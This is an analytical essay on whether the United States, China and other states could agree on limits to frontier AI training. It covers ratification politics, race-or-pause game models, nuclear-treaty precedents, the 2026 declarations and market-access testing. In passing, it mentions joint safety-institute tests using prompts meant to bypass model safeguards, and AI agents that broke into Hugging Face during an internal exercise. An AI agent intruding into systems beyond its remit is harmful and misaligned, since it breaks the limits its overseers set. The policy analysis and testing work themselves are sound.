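Clinton's party mattered as well as his timing. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a dove would have had to give up more than Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, to win support at home for going to China. They think a dove could still have gone, contrary to the saying that only Nixon could.

The model has a president, the legislator whose vote decides ratification, and a specialist in Congress who knows as much as the president about whether the adversary will comply. Each values his country's military effort at (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*), where *m* is the share of resources his own state spends on its military, *f* is the other state's share, and *g* is how much he cares about international advantage, which is high for hawks. If both states spend a quarter of their resources, anyone with a *g* below 1 would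 like to cut a little even if the other side didn't.

A dovish president might sign a treaty even if she expects the adversary to cheat, so her signature doesn't reassure the deciding legislator. A specialist's endorsement does, and he can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. His endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about the concessions, because he would have demanded more to endorse an unsafe treaty. President Obama won ratification of New START in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. By contrast, President Bush's arms treaty with Russia passed in 2003 without a single vote against it, and he made few concessions to get it through.

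An American president who wanted a training cap might have to make similar concessions at home, perhaps tighter chip export controls or more money for military AI. Those concessions could ruin the agreement abroad. In the model, the foreign state is passive, and Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra American spending. Beijing, however, would very likely object to new chip controls.

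In this model, a moderately hawkish president has the easiest time winning support at home, because his willingness to sign is evidence that the deal is safe. A president who is too hawkish signs nothing, because he won't concede even the minimum the other side would accept. President Trump, who has rejected guardrails on AI and opposes global regulation of it, currently looks too hawkish to sign. If he changed his mind, he could probably persuade Republican senators more easily than a Democrat could.

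### What Americans have said about limits

Polls suggest that most Americans favour some restraint on AI. In September 2025 Gallup reported that 80% of US adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that slowed development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question combines safety with data security, so respondents who cared only about data security could have agreed. Pew found in November 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

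A second poll is closer to the subject of a cap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work, should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper quotes the figure without a sample size. The Future of Life Institute ran the poll. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two of the paper's seven authors, though the paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result.

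Neither question, as reported, covers whether the limit should hold if China refused to accept it or whether foreign inspectors should enter American data centres, both of which a senator would have to consider. Broad support can also be shallow. Just before the Senate voted on New START, most Americans told Pew they supported it, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it.

Employees of AI developers made their own appeal for restraint in a 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their appeal is more persuasive than one from the industry's usual critics because they know things that legislators don't, and many of them would lose money if their employers grew more slowly. They resemble the informed specialist in the model by Kreps and colleagues, except that they can vouch for the danger of the technology but know no more than anyone else about whether China would keep its promises.

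### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate (The Business Times, *Trump, weakened by midterms, needs a win when he meets Xi*, 2026). Some of the winners treated the result as a mandate to regulate AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who campaigned successfully on unease about data centres in Texas and Ohio, and a new congressman from Colorado who ran on his support for state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns.

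The evidence for such a mandate is thin. News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* cites a survey in which voters named the economy, health care and the war with Iran as their top issues. People who dislike a nearby data centre also do not necessarily support a limit on training. The two main networks spending on AI policy, Leading the Future for the industry and Public First for stricter rules, both backed candidates who won, but largely stayed out of the general election. Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for advocating AI safety rules, had already lost his primary after the industry spent heavily against him.

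The new Senate is still a long way from ratifying anything. If all 55 Democrats voted for a treaty and every senator was present, the treaty would need 12 of the 45 Republicans, or 27%. In 1999, 7% of the Republicans who voted supported the nuclear test ban treaty, and in 2010, 32% supported New START. So ratification is conceivable if a treaty attracts about as much Republican support as New START did. An agreement that went through both houses as ordinary legislation would need fewer Republican senators, perhaps five if the Senate keeps its rule that 60 members must agree to end debate.

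Congress can't negotiate with Beijing, and the president decides whether to sign a treaty or send one to the Senate. Trump has promised to veto bills from the Democratic majority, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans as well as the 67 senators required for a treaty. Until January 2029, the Democrats' victory mostly gives them the power to investigate, hold hearings and refuse what Trump asks for. The Business Times reports that Chinese analysts are already asking what he can deliver without Congress.

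State laws could fill part of the gap. SB 53 already requires developers to report serious incidents to a California office. If California agreed to share those reports, the federal government could promise to pass on some of the information without waiting for a new statute. California can't make that promise itself, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their other agreements with foreign powers. Gold reports that the industry and the Trump administration also want a single federal framework to replace state rules. A framework that included a reporting duty would give an incident channel a firmer basis than California can, but one that only cancelled the state laws would leave the federal government with less to report than it has now.

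### Alarm at home and rivalry abroad

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI can widen the win-set. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. The result depends on how bad the catastrophe looks compared with the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose two equal states each have a 50% chance of eventually winning if both pause, and that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A state that races while the other pauses wins 90% of the time, but 15% of those wins end in a catastrophe worth −*C*. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 for pausing. The two are equal when *C* is about 1.96. Leaders who think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning is good will pause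 as long as the other side does, but they will race if they think it would be only as bad as winning is good.

Public alarm raises decision-makers' estimate of *C*, or at least makes it politically risky for them to ignore it. In Putnam's terms, having no agreement then looks worse, so ratifiers will accept a wider range of agreements. The outcry over nuclear testing before 1963 fits this pattern. Roussel and colleagues point to several signs that alarm about AI is growing, including open letters from researchers, though they concede that the room for a pause still looks limited. Their model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but in the United States 34 unworried senators can block a treaty even if 64 per cent of the public is frightened.

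Publicity can also shrink a win-set. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes political, it often draws in people who worry less about failing to reach an agreement, and he thinks this happened with the Panama Canal. With AI, the newcomers might be frightened of the technology or of China.

Rivalry with China gives American politicians a reason to attack almost any concession. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, Republican Senator Steve Daines praised the talks after the September summit but insisted the United States must keep its lead in AI. Democratic Senator Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the larger the winner's advantage, the more leaders must fear a catastrophe before they will pause. The temptation to race is also greatest when the two states are nearly level.

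The strength of the two pressures depends on the agreement. Fear of AI should help most with a limit that inspectors can check and that binds China as tightly as the United States, because a senator could support it as a way to restrain both AI and China. It would help much less with a cap that exempted Chinese developers or trusted them to comply without inspection. The Byrd-Hagel resolution set a similar condition on climate policy, and no senator voted against it.

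The US executive is divided as well. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who attributes the latest American chip restrictions to splits within the administration. Scott Bessent's and Marco Rubio's departments helped draft those restrictions. Both men sat beside Trump in Shenzhen when he told Xi that there would be no problem as long as the two leaders were in charge, though Trump has two years left in office.

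## Should the United States and China agree first?

The United States and China could settle the terms of an agreement between themselves and then bring in everyone else. The argument for this is that the two countries lead frontier development, that other states would follow willingly or under pressure, and that two governments can bargain faster than twenty. An agreement between the two would be enough for an incident channel, but a training cap would also need the other states to join.

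### The case for starting with two

Few people dispute that the United States and China lead in frontier AI. Scher and colleagues say most frontier development takes place in the two countries and think any deal must accommodate the strategic interests of both. On 20 November 2026, Trump ranked the United States first in the field and China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

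The leading AI companies don't keep all their computers in their home countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that new American chip rules now threaten both sources. If the rules fail to stop the renting, a Chinese promise to limit training would have to cover machines in countries that had made no such promise. Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he did, more of the world's frontier compute would be in the United States and China, and fewer host countries would have to join an agreement.

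Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. It could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on governments that refused to join. Their plan depends on other states joining, because they guess that a deal between the two countries alone would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

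Two governments can agree faster partly because they have only one relationship to manage, while twenty have 190. But with only two parties, a dispute over an unrelated issue can stop the whole process. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

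### A draft with two governments in charge

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China formal control as the only initial members of its governing Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, which presumably means the chipmaking states. Every other country could join the agreement and accept its restrictions without a seat on the council.

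The council is small so that it can change the rules quickly, which would help when compute thresholds go out of date. But most members would have to accept changes made by two governments, and a country with its own AI industry might well refuse.

The draft requires approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP and bans training above 10^24. By Belfield's estimates, GPT-2 would have needed no approval, and GPT-4 used about 20 times the permitted maximum. The ban would also have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The draft also restricts some AI research because algorithms keep improving.

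Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small legal cluster could therefore easily evade the monitoring rule, but would find it hard to break the ban.

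Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the United States and China could each run their own checks. For states that refused to cooperate, the draft provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they include a plan to build up to it in stages.

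### What happened with the nuclear treaties

The closest precedents are two nuclear treaties from the 1960s. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. For almost five years they disagreed about the inspections needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. By 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That July, negotiators met in Moscow, left underground tests out of the treaty and finished the text in ten days.

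The same three governments had failed for years to agree on a complete test ban, so the small number of parties doesn't explain their sudden success. They succeeded once they dropped the part that needed inspectors. An incident channel doesn't need inspectors either, so two governments might agree on one quickly. A training cap is more like the complete test ban.

More than 100 other governments signed the test ban within a few months, but most of them had no tests to give up. France, which had been testing since 1960, and China, which was a year away from its first test, refused to sign. Kennedy was willing to discuss nuclear help for France if it signed, but President de Gaulle turned him down. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, also asked Khrushchev about restraining China's programme, without success. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

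The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took longer. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated it. They mainly disagreed over an American plan for a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, including West Germany. After the United States dropped the plan in 1966, the two countries could write the central articles together. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank.

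Other governments then won a stronger right to civilian nuclear technology, an obligation on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

The states that mattered most to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty joined late or stayed out. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976, while France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty's sponsors were also reluctant to press friendly states. The United States stopped urging Israel to sign after 1969.

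Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-China coalition would have only a couple of years to bring in the next developers. Their agreement is also less tolerant of hold-outs than the test ban was. French and Chinese tests added to radioactive fallout, but the treaty still greatly reduced it. If one country outside the agreement built an uncontrollable superintelligence, the other countries' restraint would not protect them. However, a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips that few firms can make, so the members could probably stop a hold-out more easily than the superpowers could stop China.

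The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons while requiring other members to forgo them, whereas a training cap would fall most heavily on its two sponsors, the United States and China. That should make the cap easier for other states to accept, but it would be harder for the sponsors to agree on.

The most useful lesson for a cap may be that two governments can write the text first without being bound first. The United States and the Soviet Union had no obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 40 states besides the three sponsors had ratified it, which took 20 months. A US-China cap could similarly wait for the main chipmaking and host states to ratify it. Both countries could keep training until then.

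### When would each side prefer to pause?

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues present a race-or-pause model that gives the conditions under which each of two rivals would stop. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win later.

The result depends on five quantities:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far the leader is ahead
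- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser is just as well off as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control of the technology, *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes a lead less decisive when it is high
- the safety level, *s*, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, to reflect the 15% risk of catastrophe

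If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ at 0.1, that factor is about 4.5, so if the two states were level, racing alone would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Let *L* be a state's probability of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state will also pause when

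*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

If its rival races, it will pause only when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

The table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. It gives the lowest value of *C* at which each state would pause.

| State | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0.04 | 2.9 |
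| Laggard with a 20% chance of winning | 3.1 | 14.8 |

When the two states are level, they race if both think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, an outcome the paper calls "Preemption". If both think it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise ("Trust"). Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect the other to do ("Safe Harmony").

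When one state is an 80% favourite, the laggard is the obstacle to a joint pause. The leader would join almost any pause, since it will probably win anyway and racing mainly adds risk. But a joint pause would give the laggard only a 20% chance of winning, so it races if *C* is below 3.1. If *C* is below 2.9, the leader races in response. In these formulas, mutual racing is hardest to avoid slightly away from parity, when one state is roughly a four-to-one favourite, although the paper associates it with near-parity.

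In the fourth outcome, "Subversion", the leader takes precautions and the laggard tries to overtake it. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, this happens only when *C* is between 2.9 and 3.1, but a larger lead widens the range. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would pause even against a racing rival once *C* passed about 1.0, while the laggard would race until *C* reached about 3.7.

Verification would help most in the Trust case, because each state wants to pause and doubts only whether the other will. A laggard that prefers to race even when it is certain its rival has paused needs a benefit for pausing or a penalty for racing, and the model includes neither.

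The results are sensitive to the inputs. If the loser kept some of the benefits, with *W* at 0.7, level states could sustain a joint pause once *C* reached 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because extra speed gives a smaller advantage. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the threshold for *C* would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of researchers and admit that such surveys leave a lot of uncertainty. They also expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain, which supports starting with two states but also raises doubts about whether two are enough.

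The model's definition of a pause matters even more. The leader accepts so readily because the pause preserves its lead and it will probably win later. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues could last for decades and would give up the American lead, so the leader's willingness to pause in this model is weak evidence that Washington would sign the ban.

### Would a likely winner sign an equal treaty?

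In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a treaty that treats both sides equally. The guarantees are security processors attached to AI chips, which could prove how someone had used a chip or prevent forbidden uses. In an appendix, they examine whether two states would join such a treaty and when they would comply with it.

The treaty is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth *U*, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the state's chance of winning otherwise, the state should join when

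*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that *U* might be 1.5 and *d* might be 10%. A state would then join if its chance of winning were below 74%. They add that a state with an 80% chance might still join, given plausible values. It would not join with the values in their example, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. The favourite would need to believe the risk was above about 17%, or the laggard would have to offer concessions that made the treaty at least 8% more valuable to the favourite. Aarne and Petrie also mention such concessions.

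This result depends heavily on the value of winning, *U*. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that always want more resources, for which *U* could be from 2 to 10, and states that are nearly content with what they have. At *U* = 2, with the same 10% risk, even a state with a 56% chance of winning would stay out of the treaty. Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the treaty look more attractive than it probably is. If losing safely were worth 0.5, racing would be worth 1.17 to the 80% favourite.

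The paper also says that if the risk exceeds 1/*U*, cooperation is stable whatever a state's chance of winning. But the threshold from its inequality is 1 − 1/*U*. At *U* = 1.5, the risk therefore has to exceed one-third, rather than the two-thirds given by 1/*U*.

The two models differ on which side is harder to persuade. In Roussel and colleagues' model it is the laggard, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage, whereas in Aarne and Petrie's it is the leader, because the treaty removes that advantage. A negotiator who plans backward from the party hardest to persuade therefore has to know the agreement's terms before she can identify that party.

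The United States seems to want terms that preserve its lead. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the country appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent supported that reading when he told CNBC that American labs must stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, as AsiaOne reported. By Roussel and colleagues' reasoning, China would then be the reluctant party.

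### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Washington and Beijing tried bilateral talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

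The United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the new dialogue the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The two teams then discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before the September summit in Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported China's confirmation of these discussions. Berkowitz reports that Bessent used the meetings to work on the incident channel. ThePrint quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

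The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September and said the next meeting would take place by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both countries agreed to the channel and to faster work on military crisis communications. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). UA.News reports that defence officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

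The evidence for much of what followed comes from one government's statements. On 10 November Bessent said that the new dialogue existed and that the two countries were establishing the incident channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the exchange of testing practices to happen.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

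The next day, Bessent described the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report supports human control in general but mentions no specific limits on military systems. The article also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

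Trump made a larger claim on the same day, saying that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. This claim can be consistent with the opposition to global regulation he had expressed in Shenzhen, because a private arrangement between two leaders is not a global rule. It would also suit a president who wants no wider body to constrain American companies. But the leaders could put a commitment in writing when they wanted to. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

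Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The agenda is already crowded. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. China preserved the truce on 24 November by extending its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. But its commerce ministry says the new American chip rules violate the leaders' understandings, and it has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times.

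### How much further can they go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a narrower gap makes the laggard easier to persuade but the leader harder. McGuire still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

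McGuire would be too pessimistic if Trump's guardrails became a text that both governments published and that limited what their developers could do. Nothing released since Shenzhen comes close to that.

Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks each government should set domestic reporting rules for its own developers before the two agree on a notification threshold. He also expects the channel between them to need technical staff.

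Triolo's order makes sense for incidents inside a company, which a government may never hear about without a reporting law. It matters less for an attack on a hospital or a power grid, which the victims would notice and report. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The two countries could set up a line for that before either legislature passes a reporting law.

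## Can other states start without the United States and China?

Other states can start without the United States and China by forming an open coalition, in which they agree on rules among themselves and let any state that accepts the terms join later. They can't order an American or Chinese company to stop a training run at home, so their influence would be indirect. They could keep untested models out of their markets, withhold the machines and materials that chipmakers need, or put political pressure on states that stay out.

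Governments published two declarations in the autumn of 2026 that such a coalition could build on. Neither is legally binding.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. The original text has 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Kenya signed. So did the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which host data centres.

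The call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

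The call is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. It demands testing from companies, but no signatory commits to passing a law that would require testing. The call sets no deadline, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it also creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds for later negotiation.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

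President Macron of France then held his own meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call. Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. All three took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories. Alternatively, the three may have signed after Canada published its list, which Canada said it was still updating.

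Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Canada's also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Neither list includes a Chinese company. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not join, and that the US government did not sign even though Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussion.

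The developers of frontier models among the signatories commit to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use
- work on a governance structure with clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight

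Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Governments, companies and researchers together promise a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository for non-sensitive test findings. On incidents, they recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The Paris text is weaker on testing than the September call. Developers need only support testing in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits some outside evaluators could carry on as before. This may have been a concession to get companies to sign. The promise on shutdown mechanisms is stronger, because it covers unreleased models, but the text doesn't say what would oblige a company to use them.

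Libnanews (2026) notes that the French government's announcement sets no timetable or sanctions. The companies also did not agree on a common limit on risk, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Ottawa law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau says he has nothing against the content but expects the declaration to fail without regulators to follow it up. The wording also varies by country, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

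### Tests as a condition of market access

The idea of using market access to spread AI safety rules internationally goes back to a 2023 report by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The report proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how states oversee AI and certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, that meet them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. A state might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate, so each new member would add to the pressure on states still outside.

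The proposal borrows from existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. In aviation, for example, the United States assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a country fails, its airlines can't open new routes to the United States, however careful each airline is. This gives the airlines a strong reason to lobby their government for better regulation.

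Certifying countries has an important advantage over testing products, because a certifier would also ask whether the home government supervises training and internal use. A rule about products applies only when a company wants to sell something, but a developer can do harm with a model it has never sold. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal exercise. The disadvantage of certifying countries is that a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its government refused to regulate.

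Nobody has set up the organisation. The EU's AI Act is the closest equivalent in force, but it regulates developers rather than countries. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

Market access can change what the leaders do only if the market is worth more to developers than the cost of complying. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. One medium-sized market was enough to bring about those changes, but they cost far less than a test that delayed a frontier model by several months would.

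The developer must also be unable to satisfy the coalition with a separate or later release. Suppose members require three months of testing before a model goes on sale. A developer could release the model in the United States in January and in the members' markets in April, and Americans would use an untested model in the meantime. Meta treated Europe differently in 2024, when it withheld a multimodal model there, citing regulatory uncertainty. The coalition could instead admit only models that had passed the tests before their first release anywhere. A developer that released a model in the United States before it passed would then lose the members' markets for that model altogether. This rule would do little about models that people can download for free, since their developers may earn almost nothing in the members' markets.

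Members would also have to withstand retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A coalition that depends on American chips would find the threat to chip exports especially hard to ignore. The aviation and finance schemes that Trager and colleagues took as models never faced this problem, because the United States took part in them and much of the pressure to comply came from its market.

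Finally, the members need to apply the same tests to the same models, and they are far from doing so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. A model could therefore need a test in one member state and fall outside the rules in another. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. States that do so can still accept each other's test results, but only if they trust each other's testing.

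### What the safety institutes have tested together

Several governments have been working on that trust since 2024 through a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not one of those ten members, but the United States is, so other governments can develop tests with American experts even when the White House rejects their declarations.

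The institutes ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, several of them tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for general knowledge, accuracy in answering from a given text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the result.

The second exercise examined whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Institutes tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, using prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as prompts meant to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English. The institutes also used an AI model to grade the answers and concluded that people still needed to check its grades.

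The third exercise tested agents. One group of institutes looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cyberattacks. They said their main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rate the models. An agent's score can depend on how many attempts and how much computing power the testers allow it, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether the same agent is dangerous.

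If a coalition bars a model from its market because the model failed a test in Singapore, and the developer can show that it passed in Ottawa, the ban will be hard to defend in court or in a trade dispute. The exercises have made such disagreements easier to diagnose. But none of them decided whether a developer could release a model, and a method that works on an open model whose developer is indifferent to the result may work less well on a frontier model whose sale depends on passing.

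### Control over chipmaking inputs

A few other countries could slow AI development in both the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips, and ASML depends on German optics and lasers. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves.

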